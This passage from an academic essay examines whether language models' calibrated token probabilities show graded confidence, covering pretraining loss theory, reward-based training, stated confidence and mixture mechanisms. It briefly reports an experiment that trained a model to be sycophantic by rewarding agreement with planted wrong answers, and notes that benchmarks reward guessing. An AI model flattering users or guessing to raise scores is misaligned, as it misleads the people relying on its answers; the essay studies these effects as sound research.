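The researchers gave the model five solved examples with each question and drew 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They reduced each answer to its core and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Simple text matching was usually enough for mathematics, and they used a second language model for the rest. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. They then checked whether the largest group's answer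 was correct.

In symbols, the 50 draws estimate

$$\pi(k)=\sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k}p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability that the model writes the string $z$, and $B(z)$ is the group to which $z$ belongs. The probability of a meaning is thus the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to express it, which largely removes the problem of paraphrase.

The study covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets contained mathematics problems, one at primary-school level and one at competition level. The other two were TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for models. The study included over 650 experiments, which varied the model, question set and style of answer.

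Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On the competition-level problems, for example, three pretrained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 in these two styles. The same models were much less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering.

Size made little difference. Models with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and among pretrained models that answered directly, accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. Nakkiran and colleagues note the contrast with earlier multiple-choice results, where larger models were better calibrated. A small model that often doesn't know the answer can be calibrated if its 50 answers are spread over many groups. So good calibration of this kind doesn't show that a model knows much about the subject.

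These results support the second premise well for pretrained models' top answers, at least on ordinary quiz and mathematics questions. They are weaker evidence about single questions. With 50 draws, the estimate of a true probability of 0.7 can easily fall anywhere between 0.57 and 0.83, so the confidence measured on one question is rough even when the average over thousands is good.

### Why a miscalibrated model could lower its loss

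Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation, based on the pretraining loss, for why a model that learned to predict tokens would be calibrated about the meanings of whole answers. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The sum of this loss over the tokens of an answer equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole answer.

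A miscalibrated model could lower its loss through a simple adjustment to its probabilities. For example, a model might give its largest group of answers a probability of 0.7 on a large set of questions, when the group is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in that group by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, gives the group a probability of 0.6 and lowers the average loss on these questions by about 0.023.

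The same holds in general. Let $q$ be the probability of the largest group and $a$ the share of questions on which it is right. If one multiplies the group's probabilities by $e^{\tau}$ and rescales, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\left(1-q+q\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\tau.$$

At $\tau=0$, the slope of this curve is $q-a$. If the model is overconfident, $q$ is larger than $a$ and a slightly negative $\tau$ reduces the loss; if it is underconfident, a slightly positive $\tau$ does. If $q=a$, the slope is zero, and since the curve is convex, no other value of $\tau$ gives a lower loss.

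Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind, even one with a different $\tau$ for each level of confidence, reduces its loss on those questions. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. This reduction shrinks faster than the error. At a confidence of 0.7, correcting an error of 0.1 reduces the loss by about 0.023, as in the example, while correcting an error of 0.02 reduces it by only about 0.001, so we should expect training to remove large errors and leave some small ones.

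The theorem doesn't show that training removes the available gains, so Nakkiran and colleagues informally assume that pretraining leaves no reduction in loss that the model could easily have learned. They cite partial support from a theorem that Błasiok and colleagues published in 2024. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can't reduce the loss of the best network in a family of slightly larger ones. Real training isn't guaranteed to find the best network in a family, so the assumption remains a conjecture. It is a modest one, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible overall.

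The other gap concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model produces one token at a time, so it can't directly multiply the probability of every answer that means Paris. It has to change token probabilities in such a way that these answers become rarer in the end. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the right change multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

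and then rescales. Here $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if it continues with that token.

Suppose the largest group is "Paris", with a probability of 0.7, and $e^{\tau}$ is 0.64 as before. An answer can begin with "Paris", for which $g$ is 1, with "Rome", for which $g$ is 0, or with "It", which leads to "It is Paris" 70% of the time. Rescaling lowers the probability of "Paris" as the first token by about a seventh, raises that of "Rome" by a third, and leaves that of "It" unchanged. If the model writes "It", the correction has to come later in the sentence.

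Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model can make these changes if it receives the value of $g$ at every step. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent for a model that carries this information, but that it is also easy to learn is again a conjecture. From these steps, they predict that a pretrained model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings.

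To test the prediction, they added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 models. They trained these weights to give, immediately after a primary-school mathematics problem, the same final answers as the original model with the same frequencies. Where a model learned this well, the original was also well calibrated. The evidence is limited because there were only 15 cases (five models in three styles of answer), and most of the badly calibrated ones involved step-by-step reasoning, so something else about those cases may explain their poor calibration. Perhaps the most useful case is the smallest model answering in full sentences, which was poor at predicting its own answers and poorly calibrated even though it did not reason step by step.

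The explanation also accounts for why language models differ from image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of classifiers care about the number of errors and often continue training after the loss on new images starts to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises.

The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text. It doesn't predict calibration on TruthfulQA, where a good predictor of human writing would often give the popular wrong answer a high probability. But Kadavath and colleagues found large models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labeled with letters. This doesn't refute the theory, which gives conditions under which calibration should appear without ruling it out elsewhere. It suggests that something else can also produce calibration,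 or that the lettered format makes TruthfulQA more like ordinary text than one would think.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model should be calibrated on each of several sets of questions separately if it can easily distinguish the sets. A language model can distinguish geography questions from medical ones, so pretraining should tend to remove errors that cancel out in a calibrated record, like Ada's, where 0.7 was too low for one subject and too high for the other. The theory gives less reason to trust the probabilities of answers other than the top one. When there are many possible answers, calibrating all their probabilities jointly would require a set of adjustments too large to learn, so a model's probability for its top answer can be accurate even when the others are wrong.

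### What the explanation does to the argument

This account explains calibration without appealing to belief. Nakkiran and colleagues expect some version of it to hold for other systems trained to minimise the same kind of loss, including networks that model numerical data rather than text. A simple formula that predicts rain from air pressure can be calibrated for the same reason, even though it has no confidence in its predictions. If the training procedure is enough to explain calibration, it is hard to defend the fourth premise, that graded confidence is the best explanation.

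Explaining calibration by the training loss is compatible with explaining it by credences. The loss explains how a network came to have calibrated outputs, while a credence would be part of what produces the output on a given question. Similarly, a human forecaster may have become calibrated through years of feedback and still be 70% sure of rain. But this compatibility shows only that a model might have credences. If training tends to make outputs calibrated whatever goes on inside the network, we should expect calibration with or without credences, so finding it is little evidence either way.

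The condition about self-prediction gives a defender of the argument more support. To be calibrated when answering in full sentences, a model must "know" (the quotation marks are Nakkiran and colleagues') how likely it is to give an answer that means Paris before it has settled on the wording. Such a state would come in degrees, concern a meaning rather than a particular string of words, and exist before the answer does. A mentalist about credences could reasonably see it as a candidate for a degree of confidence.

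However, the information is about what the model will write. The theory explicitly doesn't require the model to know which answer is correct. In a person, the probability of giving an answer and the confidence that it's correct are different quantities. Someone who is 70% confident that the capital is Paris, and who wants to be right, will say "Paris" every time, so her probability of saying it is close to 1. Treating the model's probability of writing "Paris" as its confidence that the capital is Paris requires assuming that the model doesn't choose its answers as she does.

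It is also unclear whether a calibrated model uses the information. In the experiment, added weights learned to predict the model's answers, which shows that the prediction was easy to learn from what the model already computes, but not that the original network contained a finished estimate. Once a model is calibrated, the adjustment that would have needed $g$ is zero. The theory therefore requires only that the information was accessible during training, not that a state carrying it shapes each answer.

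When the options are lettered, the self-prediction condition is almost trivial, because the probability that the answer will be A is just the probability of the next token, which the network computes anyway. So in the original example, where the model puts 0.7 on the letter A, self-prediction adds nothing to calibration. It does add something for free answers. If I had to choose between the readings, I would say that calibration on free answers is some evidence that a model has information about what its answer will be, but not yet evidence that it has a degree of confidence in the answer's truth.

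### Text, responses and events

In the position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) discuss the difference between writing an answer and taking it to be true. They distinguish between estimating how a text continues, choosing the best response, and estimating the probability of an event. They argue that researchers often treat the resulting probabilities as the same, although a model that does one of these tasks perfectly may give the wrong probabilities for another.

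Their example is a coin with a 0.6 chance of landing heads. Models tend to generate "heads" too often, even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, so a model that estimates how a text about the coin continues might give "heads" 0.8. A model that has to predict the next toss should give "heads" 1, since always saying "heads" is right 60% of the time, while saying it at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). Only a model that estimates the probability of the event itself should give "heads" 0.6.

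Reward-based training pushes a model towards the best response, but Wagner and Abend point out that the same problem can arise in pretraining. If a text asks for a prediction about a coin biased towards heads, and the people who wrote such texts picked the likelier outcome, a perfect model of the text will put nearly all its probability on "heads". Token probabilities match event probabilities only if the training text reports events faithfully and in the right proportions, which it often doesn't. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

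Wagner and Abend recommend that users have a model write out its probabilities, for instance "heads, 60%", instead of reading them from the token probabilities. The written number is clearly about the event, although it may be a bad estimate. They also doubt that grouping answers by meaning solves the problem in general, because it is unclear where an answer such as "probably heads" belongs. Nakkiran and colleagues used a model to group answers and told it to remove all extra words. "Probably Paris" would then presumably count as "Paris", and "probably", which a person would use to express doubt, would not affect the measured confidence.

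Their distinction seems to me less damaging for quiz questions than for coins. On quiz questions, pretrained models' probabilities match their success rates. If the models gave the best response, they would put nearly all the probability on the answer they rated most likely and be overconfident wherever they made mistakes. The probabilities probably match because a text that starts with five correctly answered questions nearly always continues with another correct answer. A model that estimates how the text will continue is therefore also estimating which answer is correct, and most of its uncertainty about the text comes from uncertainty about the facts.

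This is probably the best support for the step from tokens to propositions, but it depends on the prompt. After five wrong answers, the text resembles the weak pupil's exam, and a good predictor should lower the probability of the correct answer even though its information about the world has not changed. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that pretraining is a form of imitating people and their tests do not distinguish the truth from what humans say.

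### Calibration by imitation

Lin and colleagues worried about imitation of confidence stated in words, which a model could copy directly. Token probabilities are harder to copy, because a writer who is 70% sure of an answer usually writes the answer without stating her confidence. If 70% of writers gave the same answer, a model could learn that frequency from the text, but answers that 70% of writers give need not be right 70% of the time.

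The results for models of different sizes also count against the idea that models simply copy human confidence. If a weak and a strong model both copied the confidence of the same human writers, the weak one should be overconfident, because it would be as confident as the strong one but right less often. Nakkiran and colleagues found that weak pretrained models were calibrated too, so their confidence must be lower, in line with their own success rates.

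Kadavath and colleagues provide some more direct evidence. They took two models of the same design, each with 12 billion parameters but pretrained on different text, and trained both to predict whether they could answer trivia questions. The first model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 0.46 on questions that only it got right, and 0.41 on questions that only the second got right. The second model showed the reverse pattern, with 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on the other's. The general difficulty of the questions can't explain why each model's predictions were higher on its own. But the differences are small and appeared after training for this task, so they are weak evidence about the token probabilities of a pretrained model without that training.

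In a better version of the imitation objection, the model is itself uncertain about what a writer will put next, rather than copying anyone's confidence. This uncertainty would reflect what the model has learned, so it fits both of these findings, but it would still be uncertainty about text. When the imagined writer is reliable, uncertainty about the text and uncertainty about the facts produce the same probabilities, so calibration on ordinary quiz questions doesn't distinguish them. Researchers would have to test prompts in which the writer is predictably wrong, and look for something in the network that continues to favour the true answer while the token probabilities favour the false one.

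## Calibration after reward-based training and step-by-step reasoning

The good calibration results so far come from pretrained models. Most people instead use chatbots that have gone through reward-based training, and many of these write out long reasoning before they answer. The second premise, that the probabilities are calibrated across questions, needs separate evidence for these chatbots.

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to answer letters on part of MMLU with how often those letters were right. The pretrained model's calibration error was 0.007. After further training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, it was 0.074.

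Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar the year before. Their reward-trained model was badly calibrated at temperature 1, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. A higher temperature moves probabilities closer together, so the model had been overconfident.

Developers have published little on the subject since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They note that they may have missed isolated cases. Still, most public evidence about calibration after reward-based training now comes from smaller models with published weights.

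### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Besides pretrained models, Nakkiran and colleagues tested models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Many of these were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was only pretrained. The second had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict sample responses with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The third had then gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in pairs of responses. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was significantly miscalibrated. This is only one family of models, but it suggests that a model can stay calibrated through further training that uses the same kind of loss.

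A low calibration error can also be misleading. If a model gives probability 1 to every answer, its calibration error equals its error rate, which is the highest calibration error an overconfident model with that error rate can have. An overconfident chatbot that gets 97% of a quiz right therefore has a calibration error of at most 0.03, even if it gives its doubtful answers the same probability as the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among overconfident models, apart from this limit.

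Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to damage calibration by training Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, its calibration error was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 after it. A difference of this size would often arise by chance (permutation test, p = 0.38). Sahoo uses "collapse" to describe where the trend might lead rather than this result.

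This is weak evidence that calibration survives reward-based training. The training was short, and the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo is also unclear about what the original model was, describing it in one place as raw pretrained weights but attributing its resistance to instruction tuning in another. Its calibration error was already higher than that of GPT-4 after reward-based training, so it may have lost its calibration before the experiment began.

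### Why rewards concentrate probability

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a large set apart, and A is right on 70% of them and B on 30%. Its average pretraining loss is lowest if it gives A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose it writes one letter per question and gets a reward of 1 if the letter is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it writes A with probability $x$, its average reward is

$$0.7x+0.3(1-x)=0.3+0.4x,$$

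which is highest at $x=1$. The pretraining loss is a proper score, so the best policy under it is to give the actual frequencies. The reward is not a proper score, and the best policy under it is always to choose the likelier answer.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the earlier distribution, which keeps the probability from going all the way to 1. If $\pi_0$ is the earlier distribution, $r(y)$ the average reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ the weight of the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best new distribution is

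$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose there are two answers and the pretrained model gives A a calibrated probability $p$. The average rewards are then $p$ and $1-p$, and the log-odds of A, which equal the difference between the two logits at temperature 1, become

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

The first term comes from pretraining and the second from the reward. When $p$ is not too far from 0.5, the second term is about $1/(2\beta)$ times the first. Training then multiplies the log-odds by nearly the same factor on all such questions, which is also the effect of lowering the temperature. With $\beta=1/3$, the factor is 2.5:

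| Calibrated probability before reward-based training | After it, at temperature 1 | After it, at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

This calculation is idealised and does not reconstruct what Kadavath and colleagues did. But it suggests why adjusting a single temperature could restore most of the calibration lost in reward-based training, and why the adjustment would work least well for extreme probabilities.

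In practice, the reward often depends on a rater's approval rather than on whether the answer is right, which can add further errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, and a developer who trains for a high score will reward guesses.

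A reward could also favour calibration. If a model had to state the probability that its answer was correct and was penalised by the Brier score, it would do best by stating 0.7 when the answer had a 70% chance of being correct. This would make the stated number accurate, but it would not stop the token probability of the letter A from approaching 1.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the final letter depends on what it has just written. If $r$ stands for a piece of reasoning, the overall probability of answering A is

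$$p(\text{A})=\sum_r p(r)\,p(\text{A}\mid r).$$

Suppose 70% of the reasoning a model might write for a question concludes that A is right, and 30% concludes that B is. After writing "so the answer must be B", the model may well give the letter B a probability of 0.99, because text seldom contradicts the sentence before it. This 0.99 mostly reflects how well the letter agrees with the reasoning. The 70/30 split is visible only if someone runs the model many times. If A is right on 70% of such questions and B on the rest, a single run will give the right answer 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), although the final letter gets a probability of 0.99 in either case.

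The 0.99 could still be a reasonable confidence. Someone who has worked through a sum may rightly be surer of the result than she was at the start. But her confidence should drop if she notices a mistake in the working, whereas a model that merely continues the text consistently would give 0.99 whether the reasoning was good or bad. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention a finding that fits such a model. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user, even though the source has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

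Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the problem with the final token by drawing 50 complete responses and counting how many reach each answer. Even so, both pretrained and instruction-trained models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The pretrained models were underconfident. On primary-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 responses was well below 100%. This can happen if, for example, 60% of the responses reach the right answer and the other 40% are spread over many wrong ones. The instruction-trained models were also underconfident on the primary-school problems, but overconfident on competition-level ones.

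It is hard to say what such a share would be a credence in. A share of 0.6 is accurate as the chance that a single run gets the answer right, but far too low as a degree of confidence in the most common answer. The model also can't know which answer is the most common during a single run, because it has no access to the other 49.

### Losing the evidence without losing the information

If calibration is what justifies reading token probabilities as credences, we lose that justification after reward-based training. We could then read credences off the pretrained Mistral-7B but not off the version trained on preferences, which is odd because the second presumably retains most of what the first learned about geography.

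If a model becomes less calibrated after reward-based training, that weakens the evidence that it has credences, but it isn't evidence against them, since overconfident people have credences too. The training may also change how a model's confidence, if it has any, relates to what it writes. A reward for right answers pushes a model to behave like a person who is 70% sure the answer is "Paris" but says "Paris" every time. A probability of 0.99 after training is therefore compatible with an internal confidence of 0.7, and also with the model having no internal state of confidence.

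The success of rescaling suggests that much of the information survives. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) also found that, on multiple-choice questions, chat models still give higher probabilities to answers that are more likely to be right, although the probabilities no longer match the success rates. Anyone looking for credences in these models then has to decide which temperature reveals them.

Keeling and Street choose the training temperature (usually 1) because the probabilities at that temperature are the estimates the model formed as training corrected its wrong predictions. They argue for sampling from the full distribution for the same reason. Some common sampling methods leave out less likely tokens, and leaving out enough of them can make almost any model look consistent.

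For a pretrained model, the training temperature of 1 is also roughly the calibrated one, so we don't have to choose between them. After reward-based training, the two can differ. For example, A might have a probability of 0.89 at temperature 1 and 0.69 at a calibrated temperature of 2.5. If we take the probabilities at temperature 1 as credences, we have to say that the model became surer of A without learning anything new about the question. Keeling and Street's reason for choosing 1 also no longer applies in full, because they had next-token training in mind. Rewards for right answers change how often the model writes "A" rather than correcting its estimate of how often A is right.

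If we choose 2.5, we have fitted the temperature to the success rates, so the match is hardly evidence that the probabilities were credences. It is some evidence if the same temperature produces a match on several sets of questions, because adjusting a single number can't guarantee that. But it is then evidence that the logits contain information, which could be true of a model without credences.

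Unless we know the right temperature, we can't always say even which of two answers a model is surer of. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives 0.5 to each of two options on one question, and on another gives 0.4 to its top option and 0.2 to each of three others. It looks more confident on the first question. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities on the first question stay at 0.5, but the 0.4 rises to 0.57, so the model looks more confident on the second.

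A developer can move the temperature into the network. The last step before the softmax is linear, so dividing its weights by 2.5 produces a network that behaves at temperature 1 exactly as the original does at 2.5. If we separate what belongs to the network from what the user sets, as Keeling and Street do, then which of the two probabilities is the credence would depend on how the network got its weights.

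More powerful repairs make the problem worse. Sahoo recalibrated the models with

$$\hat z=\mathrm{softmax}(W\log z+b),$$

where $z$ contains the probabilities of the four letters, $W$ is a four-by-four table of numbers and $b$ adds a fixed amount to each letter's score. Changing the temperature is the special case in which $b$ is zero and $W$ multiplies every entry by $1/T$. Sahoo chose $W$ and $b$ on 200 questions and tested the result on the other 800. The calibration error of the sycophantic model fell from 0.107 to 0.042, which was lower than the original model's 0.060 after the same treatment. So there was little sign of lasting damage. But the accuracy also rose, from 54.3% to 57.3%, because the repair changed which letter came first on some questions. If the repaired probabilities were the model's credences, there would be questions on which it believed one answer and gave another.

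### Which models could have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues discuss the difference between pretrained and reward-trained models in terms of belief, and they do not use calibration in their argument. To show why truth is the standard for belief, they compare believing with imagining. Someone can imagine that she is the head chef of a French restaurant without her imagining being defective because it is false, but if she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen.

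The standard for a pretrained model's states is still how well they predict text, even if the model has built up a detailed picture of the world. A false but simpler picture might predict the text better, and by that standard there would then be nothing wrong with it.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model's states can acquire truth as their standard in several ways. Raters can reward truthful answers. Developers can connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is there, or train it on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because the standard for the states depends on their function.

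On this view, the best-calibrated models are generally the ones without beliefs. A defender of the argument from calibration could reply that this is a reason to reject the view. But calibration concerns how a model's present outputs compare with the answer key, while the standard that applies to a state depends on what training selected the state for. It would be surprising if a model's calibration always showed which standard applies to its states.

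In Sahoo's experiment, one copy of the model was fine-tuned on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and another was rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers. If either kind of training gave the model's states the function of being true, it was the first. Yet the calibration errors were 0.099 and 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer training might have produced a larger difference, so the result shows only that changing the aim of training need not change calibration much.

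A model could also be well calibrated and have beliefs. Fine-tuning on answers selected for being true uses the kind of loss that favours calibration, and on Hofweber and colleagues' view it might also produce beliefs. Their view implies only that calibration does not determine whether a model has beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues have doubts about human feedback because it may reward what raters believe rather than what is true. Training on mathematics problems with an answer key largely avoids this, since the reward depends on whether the answer is right. The best candidates for having beliefs might then be models that developers train with such rewards to reason at length. But the probability of the final token is a worse guide to how sure the model was of its answer for these models than for others.

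### Confidence stated in words

Reward-trained models' own statements might be a better guide to their confidence than their token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude answer questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Yoon and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models were better at stating their confidence, so reasoning may improve a model's stated confidence even when it makes the final token's probability uninformative.

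A broader comparison from August 2026 is less favourable. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. On the eight tasks with fixed options, they compared each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the probability of the option it chose. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for pretrained ones.

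The correlation is weak partly because the numbers hardly vary. Instruction-tuned models often gave their chosen option a probability near 1 and stated a confidence near the top of the scale. The comparison between pretrained and instruction-tuned models is also imperfect, because the pretrained models saw two examples with confidence scores in the prompt, while the instruction-tuned models received instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of example scores affects the scores a model gives.

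Their experiments with prompt wording cast more doubt on stated confidence as a measure of credence. Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the token probabilities. A credence about a paraphrase or a point of grammar should not rise because of an irrelevant remark. Asking a model to report the probabilities in its final layer did not significantly improve the correlation.

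Stated confidence does contain some information about which answers are correct. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every answer counted equally, and 78.3% when they weighted each answer by its stated confidence.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a thinker arguably violates a norm of coherence if the certainty it expresses differs from its credence. A weak correlation between models' stated confidence and their token probabilities could mean that many models violate this norm. It could equally mean that at most one of these numbers measures a credence, and we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

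Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside the network to find out whether a model works out a confidence rating only when asked for one. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave it a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. In such a network, each position in the text receives information only from earlier positions, so what the model computes at the line break cannot depend on the request.

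When the researchers shifted the network's activity at the line break in a direction associated with high confidence, the later rating rose, and the opposite shift lowered it. The same intervention one position later had no effect. When they copied the activity at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the second rating fell, although its question and answer stayed the same. Cutting the connections from the place where the model gives its rating back to the question and answer changed the ratings no more often than a control test did. In a shorter prompt, cutting the connection to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as in the control. The model seems to evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

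This evaluation is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The stored state comes in degrees, exists before anyone asks about it, and helps cause the report. A mentalist about credences could take these findings as a better reason than good calibration to call the state a degree of confidence.

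But the additional information did not make the ratings more accurate. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model rated the right one higher 71% of the time, counting each tie as half, and the right answer's tokens had the higher average log-probability 75% of the time. So some of the information in the ratings that isn't in the token probabilities may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

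Keeling and Street raise a more general objection to stated confidence. A model draws its report at random from several that it could have given, so even if it has a credence, chance determines whether the report matches it. The internal state that Kumaran and colleagues identify may partly answer this objection, since it influences which reports are likely. One can also avoid the random draw by looking at the probabilities of all the possible ratings, such as "almost certain". But these are token probabilities too, so one still needs a reason to think that they measure confidence.

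The stored evaluation also concerns an answer the model has already given. When Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the position from which the network produces the first token of its answer, the later rating did not change. So even if the stored evaluation is a credence, it need not match the 0.7 that a network gives to the letter A before writing it, and it does not show how the network arrived at that number.

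## How mechanisms committed to one answer can give calibrated probabilities

A network can assign the letter A a calibrated probability of 0.7 even if every part that affects the answer fully favours either A or B. This possibility is the main objection to the fourth premise, that graded confidence is the best explanation of a calibrated distribution.

Here, a mechanism is a set of components inside the network that together push the output towards some answer. A mechanism is committed if, acting alone, it would give nearly all the probability to one answer. An output is split if it gives substantial probability to two or more incompatible answers. According to the objection, committed mechanisms can produce a split output, and its probabilities can be calibrated.

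### A mixture of two committed mechanisms

A hypothetical language model takes a quiz in which each question names a country and offers two cities, one of which is the capital. One mechanism in the model, Recall, pushes towards the city that the training text most often described as the capital. Another, Fame, pushes towards the better-known city. On most questions they push towards the same city, because the wrong option is usually a small town. But for Australia, Recall pushes towards Canberra and Fame towards Sydney. The rest of this example covers only the questions on which they conflict, where A is the city that Recall pushes towards and B is the city that Fame pushes towards.

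Suppose the network averages the two mechanisms' distributions, with weight $w$ on Recall and $1-w$ on Fame. Each mechanism alone would put probability 1 on its own city, so

$$p(\text{A})=w\cdot 1+(1-w)\cdot 0=w,\qquad p(\text{B})=1-w.$$

A weighted average of this kind is a mixture. It is calibrated if, for every weight $w$ that occurs,

$$P(\text{A is right}\mid \text{weight}=w)=w.$$

One of the two cities is always right, so B is then right in the remaining fraction $1-w$ of cases, and its probability is also calibrated. Neither mechanism has to promote its answer less strongly on a doubtful question than on an easy one.

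In the simplest case, the weight is 0.7 on every question. If Recall is right on 700 of 1,000 conflicts, the output is perfectly calibrated, even though nothing in the network distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. This resembles Ada's record, except that the network must use the question to determine which city gets the 0.7.

The weight can also vary. Suppose it is 0.9 on 500 questions about Europe and 0.5 on 500 others, and Recall is right on 450 of the European questions and 250 of the others. The record is then as sharp as Ben's. Any probability $p$ for one of two answers equals $p\cdot1+(1-p)\cdot0$, so no calibration record on two-option questions could rule out a mixture of committed mechanisms. But a critic who lets the weight vary must explain why it is higher for Europe. It might depend on something as crude as how often the country's name appeared in the training text. A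 defender can reply that a weight that follows Recall's reliability is the model's credence, and the two sides then disagree about what credences are.

### What averaging does to calibration

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a language model as a combination of several probability distributions, each regarded as an agent. Statisticians have long studied combining different people's forecasts in the same way. They call a weighted average of probability distributions a linear pool, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of this work, traces back at least to 1961.

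Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that pooling tends to spread a forecast out. They think this helps explain why pooling works well when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Recall and Fame are an extreme example. On the 1,000 conflicts, Recall alone would give probability 1 to answers that are right 70% of the time, a calibration error of 0.3. Fame alone would have an error of 0.7, while the mixture has an error of 0.

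Pooling has the opposite effect on forecasts that are already calibrated. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common answers, and two forecasters each see a different clue. The clues are independent given the answer, and each is right 90% of the time. Each forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 if their clue points to "yes" and 0.1 if it points to "no", so both are calibrated. When both say 0.9, their average is 0.9, but the answer is "yes" 98.8% of the time. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, found in theory and in tests on images that averaging calibrated networks lowers confidence in this way and leaves the combination miscalibrated.

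Gneiting and Ranjan cite a proof by Hora that a nontrivial average of two calibrated density forecasts (forecasts of a continuous quantity such as temperature) is never calibrated. For yes-or-no questions and fixed weights, the proof is short. Let $Y$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let $\bar p=wp_1+(1-w)p_2$ be the average of two calibrated forecasts. Calibration implies $E[Yp_1]=E[p_1^2]$ and $E[Yp_2]=E[p_2^2]$, so

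$$E[Y\bar p]=w\,E[p_1^2]+(1-w)\,E[p_2^2]>E[\bar p^2]$$

whenever the forecasts sometimes differ, because the average of two squares exceeds the square of the average. If $\bar p$ were calibrated, the two ends would be equal.

So if a model's calibrated output were a fixed-weight average of mechanisms that sometimes give different probabilities, at least one of those mechanisms would have to be miscalibrated.

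### Mechanisms that add logits

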